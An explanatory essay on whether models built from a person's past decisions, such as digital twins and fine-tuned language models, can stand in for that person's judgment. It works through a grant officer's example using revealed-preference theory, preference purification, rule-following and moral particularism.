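# Can a model of someone's past decisions stand in for their judgment?

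## What a model of a person's decisions tries to match

A model of a person's decisions is a computer program that estimates what one person would choose in a case they have not yet decided. Its makers build it from a record of that person's past decisions, answers and writings. Some of these models are short formulas with a few numbers. Others are language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in the record as text. A language model that answers as one real person is called a digital twin. Market researchers test digital twins as stand-ins for survey respondents, and research funders have begun to try out models on grant applications. A model that chooses in someone's place is a proxy, meaning a person or system whose task is to decide for someone else as they would.

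A model's fidelity is how well it matches the person, and there is more than one thing about a person to match. For example, suppose an officer at a charitable foundation has decided 500 grant applications over several years. Each application ended in a full grant, a half grant or a refusal, and the foundation has kept all the applications, the outcomes and the officer's notes. A model trained on this record must now decide application 501.

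### One application, three answers

Application 501 comes from an eight-month-old repair workshop that asks for 40,000 euros over two years. The officer reads it at the end of a long Friday, mistakes the two-year budget for a one-year budget, and refuses it as extravagant. On almost any other day, the officer would have read the figures correctly and given half, as the officer does with sound applicants who cannot show audited accounts. The officer adopted this habit to keep money away from careless groups. Suppose a colleague points out that many small groups can't afford an audit, and that the habit has mostly halved the grants of careful groups in poor districts. After thinking it over, the officer would say that the workshop and several earlier applicants should have received the full amounts they asked for.

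The refusal is what the officer would actually choose next, even if that choice is a lapse. The half grant follows from the officer's settled way of deciding, once slips of attention, haste and mood average out. The full grant follows from the officer's underlying values, which the officer would stand by on reflection. (An economist who defines preferences as patterns of choice, called revealed preferences, would dispute that the last of these is a preference.) The three coincide on most applications. For example, the officer would refuse a fraudulent budget on any day and after any amount of reflection. A model can therefore agree with the officer on hundreds of easy cases without showing which of the three it would match on a hard one.

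Making a model better at predicting the officer's next choice can make it worse at matching the officer's settled way of deciding. If the officer's lapses are random, no model can predict them, and the best guess at the next choice is the usual answer. But if the officer is consistently harsher on Fridays, a model that is given the date will predict the next choice better by also being harsher on Fridays, and its Friday decisions will then differ from how the officer decides the rest of the week.

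A similar difference appears in financial data. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reconstructs the betting histories of 2,000 accounts on public prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events. It tests how well models predict the stance an account finally takes in a market, and the direction and size of its individual trades. Giving a model the account's history helped more consistently with the stance than with the trades. A final stance only roughly corresponds to a settled way of deciding, but the result fits the idea that a record carries more information about where someone tends to end up than about each decision along the way.

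A person's settled way of deciding may include more than one possible answer. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that a copy should match all the responses a person might give in a situation, and the probability of each. For the repair workshop, the person might have a 90% chance of giving a half grant and a 10% chance of refusing.

Underlying values are harder to match, because the officer's reconsidered view of audits appears nowhere in the 500 decisions. SMU DataArts' *AI and the Future of Grantmaking* (2026) describes any model used to review applications as "a compressed version of prior human choices". It argues that such a model can make explicit what a funder has valued but cannot resolve what the funder should value. The point is about institutions, but it also holds for a single officer. The model of the officer will halve the workshop's grant every time, but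 someone reviewing its outputs may notice the effect of the audit habit.

### How people build such a model

The simplest kind is a weighted sum. A statistician turns each application into numbers, such as the applicant's age in years, the cost per participant, and a 1 or 0 for audited accounts, and lets a computer search for the weights that best reproduce the 500 outcomes:

score = w₁ × (years active) + w₂ × (audited accounts) − w₃ × (cost per participant)

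The formula gives a full grant for a score above one threshold, a half grant for a score above a lower one, and a refusal for anything below that. Audited accounts will have a large weight, but nothing in the formula shows that the officer cared about audits only as a sign of carefulness.

With a language model, the builder can work directly from the text instead of coding it into numbers. One method, fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal weights using examples. Fonner (2025), in *Responsible AI for Public Evaluation*, did this for a COVID-relief programme that gave grants to arts organisations. This is a close real counterpart to the foundation officer's case, though the record came from a panel of reviewers. Each training example had three parts: the scoring instructions, the text of an application, and the panel's score with its notes. Before fine-tuning, Fonner's small open model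 did not assess the application and instead repeated its text more than twenty times. Afterwards, it produced scores with reasons. It gave 28 points out of 35 to a project that a human reviewer had given 29 and, like the reviewer, praised the project for having lasted many years.

The other method leaves the model unchanged and puts the person's record in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used this method to build digital twins of 500 participants in a German household survey. Each prompt contained basic demographic facts and up to 728 of the participant's answers. With the full record, the raw questions and answers produced more accurate twins than a written summary of the person did, for every model they tried. They call every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures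 a whole person.

Both methods use a record of past decisions to produce a new answer. Inferring the needs and desires behind those decisions is a different problem. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict what people will do given their preferences, from inverse models, which infer preferences from what people do. Matching the officer's underlying values would require a good inverse model.

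### How to test it

Fonner's scores of 28 and 29 are encouragingly close, but a single pair of scores cannot show that a model matches any aspect of a person's judgment. A convincing note in the right tone cannot show this either because, as Brunet points out, a system can pass for human without resembling any particular person.

A proper test begins by setting part of the record aside. The builders might train the model on 400 of the officer's decisions, give it the other 100 applications without their outcomes, and count how often it agrees with the officer. If the model were tested on the decisions it was trained on, it could score perfectly just by storing the answers. For the same reason, if one organisation applied twice with nearly the same text, both applications should go in the same set. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026),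 which estimates language models' preferences separately from their decision errors, keeps all repetitions of a scenario together so that none leaks from the test into the training data. Because application 501 comes after all the others, the officer's latest 100 decisions make a better test than a random 100.

The resulting percentage means little without a baseline. If the officer refused 400 of the 500 applications, a rule that ignores what the applications contain and refuses them all matches the officer's decisions 80 per cent of the time.

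*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually full set of such comparisons. The researchers asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or for harmlessness, and let them answer "neutral". For each annotator and task, they kept 60 of 100 judgments for testing and drew examples for a language model from the other 40. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Language models given no examples from an annotator agreed with that person's judgments 45 per cent of the time on harmlessness and 50 per cent on helpfulness. In the best all-round set-up, the model saw eight of the annotator's judgments with their spoken explanations, and agreement rose to 58 per cent on harmlessness and 56 per cent on helpfulness.

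Some of that gain was specific to the annotator, since examples from other annotators helped less than the annotator's own. On items where an annotator had disagreed with the majority, and predicting the majority's answer would always be wrong, the models still predicted the annotator's exact answer a little over a third of the time. But across the experiment, they did not reliably beat a rule that always gives each annotator's most common answer. Newer models may do better than the 2024 and 2025 models He and colleagues used, but testing any model of the officer only against random guessing would still greatly overstate how well it predicts the officer's decisions.

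For digital twins the usual baseline is an "empty persona", the same language model with no information about the person. In one set-up of Kinzinger and Hartmann's German study, the empty persona scored about 0.65 on 183 held-out questions, on a scale that gives part marks for near misses. With the person's full record, the model scored 0.76. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a much smaller gain, with twins that captured individuals "only minimally better than empty personas". The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Fewer than 4 per cent of the held-out questions in the German study concern attitudes, values or personality, while many concern migration, housing, work and income, where one fact about a person often predicts another. A twin can do well on such questions and still predict poorly how the person would judge a grant application.

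A model can also be judged against how well people agree with one another. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six small and medium-sized models score 2,267 British research proposals. They stress that there is no gold standard for a proposal's quality, so they compared the models with reviewers and the reviewers with each other. On a scale where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relation, the best model's ranking correlated 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, and the reviewers' rankings correlated 0.24 with one another. The model therefore matched a given reviewer nearly as well as a second reviewer did, mainly because the reviewers agreed so little. The gap was wider for members of the final funding panels, at 0.14 against 0.38.

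The most demanding comparison is with the person's own repeat answers. If the officer sometimes decides differently when given the same application a month later, no model can be expected to match every decision. Researchers therefore often divide the model's accuracy by the person's test-retest agreement, which is how often the person gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions. The result is called normalised accuracy. A model can score 1 on this measure and still get some of the person's usual answers wrong, although many readers take 1 to mean a perfect copy. Suppose that the officer can only grant or refuse, and departs from the usual answer one time in ten, at random. Two decisions on the same application then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that always gives the officer's usual answer matches the next decision 90 per cent of the time, so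 its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. A model that has the usual answer wrong on one application in ten matches the next decision 82 per cent of the time, by the same calculation, so its normalised accuracy is exactly 1.

Repeating questions can thus help separate lapses from a person's settled way of deciding, but the answers don't reveal underlying values. An officer who always halves the grants of sound applicants without audited accounts has perfect test-retest agreement on those files, but might still disown the habit after one conversation.

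### Predicting, advising and deciding

Suppose the model's output for application 501 is a half grant. The output is a prediction if the foundation files it away and later compares it with the officer's decision. It is advice if the officer reads it before deciding, and a decision if the foundation sends the workshop an award letter based on the output alone. The model and its fidelity are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how people use the output.

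*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an AI system's autonomy, the extent to which it operates without its user's involvement, as a design choice separate from its capability. The paper defines its levels by the user's role, from operator, who is in charge throughout, to approver and finally observer. Even a very capable system can be required to consult its user before every action. Doing the work can also be separated from making the final decision, and participants in the study behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged the two separately. The officer's model could draft the letter and prepare the payment, then wait for the officer's approval.

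Funders already use models in more than one of these roles. Fonner's model is used to examine a panel's past decisions. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes an advisory system that ranks proposals through more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons, while people make the decisions. In a test on over 200 past applications, the system was as good as the organisation's generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that later won funding. The test favoured the reviewers, because their shortlists had helped determine which proposals could win. The Spanish foundation La Caixa gives its model a larger role. Science|Business reports that the model screened out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and that two human reviewers checked whether the rejections were fair.

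A model's advice can come close to being a decision, even if nobody intends it to. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient before trying them on the patient. The model can't act, but it shapes the patient's care because the clinicians act on its forecasts. A therapist may even come to treat the patient's disagreement as a symptom that the model predicted. Similarly, an officer who sees the model's forecast of "half grant" before opening a file may read the file less closely. The officer's decision then joins the record, and the next version of the model trains on it.

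In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for planning one's future medical care, some participants wanted the agent to advocate for their recorded wishes even if their families objected. Human surrogates who decide for incapacitated patients are already expected to follow a similar standard, called substituted judgment, by choosing what the patient would have chosen.

The officer's model, like any such proxy, raises two questions. The first is how far the model differs from the person's next choice, settled way of deciding and underlying values. The second is whether the size of that gap, even if it is zero, determines who may decide. Even if the model answered every future application exactly as the officer would have, the foundation would still owe the workshop an account of who had turned it down or paid it.

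## Whether choices show what a person values

Given a record like the officer's 500 decisions, economists usually look for a ranking of the options under which the officer always chose the highest-ranked one available. They call that ranking the officer's preferences. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it also captures what the officer values. If it does, a proxy with a long enough record could act on those values in cases the officer never faced.

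### From choices to a ranking

The method goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. In 1938, economists explained people's purchases by utility or preferences, which nobody could observe. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable choices alone. Later economists instead used choices to construct utility functions, formulas that score options so that the chosen ones come out highest. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to do this from a finite set of choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict new ones. The weighted sum that a statistician fits to the officer's decisions likewise predicts new decisions from past ones.

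The method depends on a consistency condition. If someone chooses an option from a set, and some of the options they passed over then disappear, they should still choose the same one. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, write c(B) for the option a person chooses from a set B. For any smaller set A drawn from B, the condition is:

if c(B) is in A, then c(A) = c(B)

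Suppose the officer has money for one last grant, and a choir, a library and a repair workshop have applied. The table shows how two officers would choose from each possible shortlist.

| Shortlist | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| choir, library, workshop | choir | choir |
| choir, workshop | choir | workshop |
| choir, library | choir | choir |
| library, workshop | library | library |

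The first officer's choices meet the condition and fit one ranking: choir, library, workshop. The second officer's choices violate the condition and fit no ranking, because a ranking can't put the choir above the workshop when the library is an option and below it once the library withdraws. Rubinstein and Salant state the general result that some ranking accounts for all of a person's choices if and only if those choices meet the condition.

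The second officer may still be sensible. Suppose the library plans a repair room that would serve the same streets as the workshop for less money. The officer first strikes out any applicant that another one beats on both service and cost, then weighs the rest. With the library in the running, the officer strikes out the workshop and picks the choir over the library. Once the library withdraws, the workshop is back in, and the officer picks it over the choir. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who chooses hotels this way, first dropping any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price. They prove that an observer can recover both steps from the choices, provided the choices meet a weaker condition. But the observer has to know what kind of procedure to look for, because someone who assumed that the officer simply picks the best applicant would see only a contradiction.

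### Evidence of a preference, or the preference itself

Choices can be evidence of a preference without being the preference. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare economics to archaeology, which uses old pots and pans to study the people who used them. An economist can likewise study something in a person's mind using only their choices as evidence. Defenders of the strong form of revealed preference theory hold instead that a preference, as economists use the word, is only a pattern in someone's choices.

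This is less odd than it sounds. Beck points out that an economist who holds the strong view uses "preference" as a technical term only in her models. She can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean what anyone else would mean. But if the view also held for what people value, a model that reproduced the officer's pattern of choices would capture everything the officer values.

The best-known objection is that a choice can rest on a false belief. In the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example, Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he has chosen death over a life with her, but nobody would conclude that he preferred death to that life. Beck gives a milder case, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. The officer's refusal of the repair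 workshop likewise rested on a misread budget.

The economist Amartya Sen raised two other difficulties. One is that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing what they believe is worse for themselves because they think they ought to. A foundation officer who loves choirs may fund food banks all year because the board has made hunger its priority. Hausman would still call this a preference, since he defines a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant, including duty. But such a ranking does not show what the officer would choose without the board's policy, and a proxy would need that information if it later worked for a different foundation.

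Sen's other difficulty is that a choice can depend on the menu. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. If the large apple has gone, the guest takes the small one. This breaks the consistency condition, though nothing is wrong with the guest's reasoning. Dietrich and List point out that several explanations fit the guest's choices equally well, such as a rule of politeness, a wish for approval, or a complicated preference about apples in company. They argue that there can still be a fact about which is correct, because the explanations lead us to expect different behaviour elsewhere and different answers if we ask the guest. (Formal results set limits on how far even a complete record of behaviour could settle such questions.)

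Dietrich and List also argue more generally that preferences are real mental states. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody sees directly, because their best theories depend on them. The best theories of decision-making include preferences and beliefs as well as choices, so they say economists should accept that preferences and beliefs are real too, unless they have reason to doubt the theories. An economist who regards a utility function as a convenient summary of choices will not find this very persuasive. The apple example is harder to explain away, because two guests who choose alike at one dinner may choose differently at the next.

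Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter, but only for settling how the economist describes the options. As Beck sets out the proposal, the description must fit what the person believes and include any feature whose believed presence or absence would change their choice. Romeo's options then become dying and living on without Juliet, and he prefers the first. On this account, the officer refused a workshop that wanted 40,000 euros for a single year. Preferences are still patterns of choice, but between options as the person saw them.

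Beck objects to the second requirement. An application has countless features, from the applicant's age to the typeface, and the economist must find out which of them would change the officer's choice. The obvious reason some features make a difference is that the officer cares about them. In that case, Thoma's method requires the same information as methods that openly start from a person's motives. A defender could answer that sensitivity to a feature is itself a pattern in choices, which an experimenter can find by varying the feature. This would preserve the definition, but the economist would still need much more than a list of past choices.

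The two sides also disagree about how finely people's preferences distinguish between options. In an example Beck takes from Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, someone drinks coffee on an ordinary day and tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. A single consistent ranking has to treat coffee before a meeting and coffee on a free day as different options. Thoma doubts that people form such detailed preferences in their heads. According to Thoma's (2023) *Reply to Hausman*, Hausman answers that ignoring context is an idealisation, justified when the context doesn't matter for the task. Thoma agrees, but replies that the level of detail that best fits people's choices may not be the level at which they think. Thoma concludes that economists should first describe the patterns in people's choices and then ask which mental states explain them.

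A last objection is that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. On this view, telling a choir without audited accounts that the officer halved its grant because the officer tends to halve such groups' grants explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2019) answers that an explanation need not name a cause and can work by unifying, which means bringing many separate facts under a few patterns. Beck uses the coffee drinker to show what economists lose if they stop at the pattern. Suppose we observe this person only on days without meetings. "Coffee over tea" then summarizes the observed choices perfectly, but it is false as an account of how the person decides, since a meeting would change the choice. A choice made on a meeting day could disprove that account, but not the summary, which covers only the choices observed.

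The critics have established that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing something about beliefs, and Thoma concedes this. The defenders have established that economists may define preferences as patterns of choice between suitably described options, and may predict people well without a theory of the mind. Neither result shows that the pattern is what a person values. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who, through a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always chooses whatever makes them least happy. This person's choices meet the consistency condition, but the resulting ranking puts the options in reverse order of how happy they make the person.

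### Taking out the mistakes

If choices reflect both what people value and their mistakes, one remedy is to remove the mistakes. Economists who try this look for purified preferences, the ones a person would have with full information and no errors of reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains this approach and rejects it.

One experiment they discuss shows why economists want such a method. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It seems irrational for the value to depend on the wording, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is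 too low or $7.12 is too high.

Economists have tried to remove errors from people's choices in two main ways. Bernheim and Rangel discard choices made while a person's attention or information was impaired, and rely on comparisons that come out the same way in all the remaining choices. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker correct the choices instead. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The doctor uses the answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, then recalculates the patient's preferences without those distortions.

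A statistician could apply either method to an officer who is harsher on Fridays, by deleting the Friday decisions or by estimating the extra harshness and subtracting it. Either way, the statistician has already decided that the Friday decisions are the distorted ones. The officer may be tired and unfair by Friday, or may have seen enough applications that week to notice weaknesses that were easy to miss on Monday. As with the mug, the inconsistency doesn't show which judgment is mistaken.

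Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a person with complete and consistent preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Even if Joe had perfect attention, memory, information and self-control, the position of the cake might still affect his choice. If his reasons don't settle whether cake or fruit is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination to take what is in front. In that case, he has made no mistake, and there is no hidden preference to recover.

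Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. If the real Joe cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that he would prefer fruit if he were thinking clearly. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had reached the counter with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. We could ask Joe which of these moods represents his true self, but his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

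The same doubt applies to the officer's reconsidered view of audits. The officer disowned the habit after a colleague described careful groups in poor districts, but might have defended it if they had talked a week after a dishonest treasurer emptied a funded group's account. People may form some preferences only when they are asked about them. The full grant for the workshop follows from the values the officer expressed in one good conversation, and the officer might have expressed different values in another, equally honest one.

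*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) is the most recent defence of a version of the approach. Fumagalli defends the theory that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer on the basis of accurate information and considered judgment. An economist can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without supposing that any inner agent produced them, because these are properties of the preferences themselves.

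One way to make this precise is to change as few of a person's aims, beliefs and intentions as possible until none conflict. The purified preferences are the ones in the resulting set. This avoids the inner agent, but there may be more than one way to remove the conflicts. Suppose the officer wants careful groups to receive full grants, has learned that many careful groups have no audited accounts, and still intends to halve the grants of groups without them. Dropping either the intention or the aim would remove the conflict, so consistency alone is not enough to choose between them. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people willingly revised inconsistent choices once they noticed the problem. This is good evidence that people care about consistency, but the people in those experiments decided for themselves what to give up.

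Purification is easiest to defend when it uses a narrow definition of a mistake. In Bernheim's definition, as Fumagalli describes it, a choice is a mistake if it rests on an understanding of the options that contradicts information the person had, and if the person would have chosen differently without that error. The refusal of the workshop qualifies, because the correct budget was on the page and the officer would otherwise have given half. Infante and colleagues also accept some cases of this kind, such as shoppers who overpay for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The harsher decisions on Fridays don't qualify unless they come from misreading. Bernheim would leave such cases undecided or give a range of values. If one person's price for a mug varied between $3 and $7 with the wording, an economist could say that its value to that person is somewhere in that range.

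Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. The doctor may make the patient's answers consistent to get a workable model, without claiming that the patient's preferences were consistent all along. A foundation could likewise use a model that evens out the officer's Friday decisions, because applicants deserve the same treatment whatever the day. The foundation would have a good reason of its own for doing this, but it would mislead applicants if it told them the evened-out decisions were what the officer really thinks.

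### Reading the officer's record

The officer decided each application as they understood it, but a model built from the officer's record is trained on the application as written. For the workshop, the record shows a request for 20,000 euros a year and a refusal. If the officer's note says "too much for one year", the builder can correct or remove the example. Without the note, the model may learn that the officer finds 20,000 euros a year extravagant for a new workshop. A single slip among 500 decisions will do little harm. But a false belief that the officer held for years, such as that small groups can get an audit for free, would affect every decision about groups without audited accounts, so averaging across those decisions would not remove the error.

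The record also omits which options were open. The officer may have given a half grant in March because half seemed right, and another in December because only enough money was left for half. A model that doesn't know the balance on each date will treat the two alike. It is also hard to check the officer's choices for consistency, because each application came up once and the foundation kept no list of which ones competed for the same money. The officer might have preferred to pay for the workshop's audit and then give the full amount, but could choose only a full grant, a half grant or a refusal, so the decision doesn't show that preference.

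Finally, the outcome of a decision doesn't show what the officer considered. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and always chooses the one on top. An observer who sees only the names will conclude that this person prefers candidate A. They also discuss people who go through a list and take the first option that is good enough, so their choice depends on the order. They argue that economists should use information like this order wherever they can observe it. A foundation often can, since its software may log the order in which the officer opened the files and which attachments went unopened. Fumagalli mentions eye-tracking, which shows whether people looked at the options, and factual questions that test whether they understood them. If the foundation's form had asked how many years the budget covered, the officer would probably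 have noticed the misreading before refusing the workshop.

Better records of this kind would help a model distinguish the officer's slips from the officer's policy, but they would not show whether the officer would still defend that policy after hearing the colleague's point about poor districts.

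## What a record of behaviour leaves undetermined

More than one account of the officer will fit the officer's record, however detailed it becomes. The mildest reason is that many different rules fit any finite list of decisions. A more serious reason is that the officer's judgment may follow no rule that anyone could write down. The most serious reason comes from a theorem about values, which shows that knowing what the officer would do in every possible case is not enough by itself to work out what the officer cares about.

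### Many rules fit the same decisions

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it out briefly. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that by "+" you used to mean addition, and not another function called "quus":

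x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Every sum you have done then fits both addition and "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If you meant quus all along, the answer to 68 + 57 that agrees with your past use is 5.

The officer's decisions leave the same gap. Suppose none of the 500 applicants asked for more than 100,000 euros. The officer may have been following the rule "halve the grant if a sound applicant has no audited accounts". But the decisions fit equally well with "halve it if the request is for 100,000 euros or less, and otherwise refuse". If a sound choir with no audited accounts asks for 120,000 euros, it gets half under the first rule and nothing under the second. A careful officer could easily hold the second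 rule, whereas nobody takes quus seriously as an account of what people mean by "+".

Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about you, whether about the sums you have done or about your mind, settles which function you meant. An obvious reply is that people have dispositions as well as a history. You would have answered 125 if someone had asked you last year for 68 + 57, and there is presumably a fact about what the officer would have done with a request for 120,000 euros.

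The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems for this reply. First, addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, including numbers too long to read in a lifetime, which nobody has a disposition to add. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* quotes Kripke as saying that the totality of a person's dispositions is also finite. Second, someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit has a disposition to give wrong answers, but still means addition. Third, a disposition determines only what you will answer, not what you ought to answer given what you mean by "+".

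Finitude is less of a problem in the officer's case than in arithmetic, because the officer will only decide applications short enough to read. The other two problems matter more. A complete list of the officer's dispositions would include the harshness on Fridays, but would not show whether that harshness is a mistake.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Kripke was right to reject dispositions as an answer to the sceptic. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) treats that rejection as both important and controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes non-reductionism as the other widely discussed answer. On this view, it is a fact that someone means addition by "+", but that fact cannot be restated in terms of behaviour or anything else. Either answer might defeat the sceptic, but neither would help someone who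 has only the 500 decisions.

Statisticians meet a version of this problem in ordinary work. Suppose the foundation records whether each applicant has audited accounts, paid staff and a previous grant. Those three yes-or-no facts make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. If the officer has dealt with five kinds, and has always funded or always refused each one, then eight rules still fit the record, because a rule can give either answer for each of the three remaining kinds. Under four of these rules, applicants of any one remaining kind get a grant, and under the other four they are refused. With twenty such facts there would be over a million kinds of applicant, and 500 decisions could cover at most 500 of them.

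Harman and Kulkarni (2009) argue in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* that picking the rule that best fits the data makes sense only if the learner considers a limited set of rules. Without a limit, the data allow every possible inference about new cases. A statistician who fits a weighted sum to the officer's decisions has set one such limit.

The mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked out how tight the limit on the set of rules has to be. It depends on the largest number of cases for which the set contains a perfectly fitting rule, whatever the outcomes. For example, a straight line on a graph of applications by age and cost can separate the grants from the refusals for three suitably placed applications, however the officer decided them. No four applications have this property, so the number for straight lines is three. If the number is finite, then with enough data the best-fitting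 rule will very probably predict almost as well as the best rule in the set.

This guarantee is strong, but the best rule in the set may still predict badly if the officer doesn't decide by adding things up. In its simplest form, the theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the foundation begins to accept requests for 120,000 euros, a model's success with smaller requests doesn't guarantee success with the larger ones. People and computers still generalise well from limited examples all the time, often by preferring simpler rules, which would favour addition over quus. The many-rules problem therefore shows that a model needs assumptions beyond the record, but doesn't show that the model will fail.

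### Judgment that follows no stated rule

So far we have supposed that the officer follows some rule and that the model's task is to find it. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubts that a mature moral outlook follows such a rule. Following Aristotle, he holds that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. However subtly someone turned their outlook into a code, cases would come up in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. They need not have changed their mind, since their view was "not susceptible of capture in any universal formula".

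McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even though respecting it will upset somebody else. So a kind person must also be able to tell when fairness matters more. McDowell thinks nobody can draw up a ranking of concerns in advance that would settle this for every situation. Instead, a good person sees one fact about the situation as the salient one. For example, someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact.

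Suppose a choir has no audited accounts because its treasurer died a week before the audit, and the officer gives the full grant. The officer could add a bereavement exception to the audit rule. The next month, a flood destroys a library's papers. The officer could add floods too, but any such list ends with something like "and so on", and a reader has to understand the point of the list to continue it.

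McDowell rejects the common feeling that consistent judgment must have a formula behind it. He uses Wittgenstein's example of someone who has learned to add 2 but writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008. Nothing they did earlier ruled this out. We are right to expect 1002, but McDowell thinks our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that a hidden mental mechanism would add nothing to it. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, then moral judgment can depend on it too and still be rational. The argument makes a good case that people can judge consistently without consulting a formula. It is weaker evidence that no formula would fit their judgments. For that claim, McDowell relies mostly on how implausible a complete moral code seems.

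The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view, called particularism, gives a further reason to doubt such codes. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. A remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and an especially good reason if the mood is unduly sombre. Similarly, a long track record helps an applicant to the foundation's general fund, but may count against an applicant to a fund for newcomers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers a cautious version of the view perhaps the most defensible. On this version, some moral principles may exist, but they are at best "crutches" that a morally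 sensitive person would not need.

A simple weighted sum gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can't represent a feature that counts in favour in some cases and against in others. A statistician can repair this by giving track record one weight in the general fund and another in the newcomers' fund. Dancy's opponents, called generalists, similarly point out that reasons may vary from case to case in a regular way. On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy has answered that if reasons do vary, any principles that happened to fit them all would be "cosmic accidents".

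Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that such principles would be no accident. They start from how descriptive facts change our verdicts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. When we learn that breaking it saved a life, we judge the act right, and when we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgment. People learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples, and then apply them to new cases in ways others can follow. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if the acts we call right had no descriptive pattern in common, so there must be such a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

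McDowell has a reply to this too: a pupil's ability to go on to new cases after seeing only a few looks even more remarkable if we suppose that the pupil has worked out a universal formula from them. He prefers to say that teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices, and that this relies on a shared human nature. This is a reasonable account of how people learn, but what they learn could still have a pattern. The argument from learning is good evidence of a pattern in the kinds of case that people learn from and mostly agree about. It is much weaker evidence that the pattern continues into entirely new cases, where, as some particularists accept, even a wise person's skill can fail.

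### Whether a trained model escapes the argument

A language model fine-tuned on the officer's decisions seems well suited to this, because nobody has to write down the officer's rule. The model learns from examples and some explanation, much as McDowell's pupil does. Language models are neural networks, which Dancy suggested could help explain how someone might classify situations without principles.

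Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, raises doubts about that suggestion, using small neural networks that classify moral cases. The argument relies on surveyable standards, meaning standards short and simple enough for a person to take in. People who argue by analogy judge how similar two cases are along several dimensions, and they can use such standards to try to describe those dimensions. A network that contains no written principle may likewise sort cases along dimensions that someone could describe.

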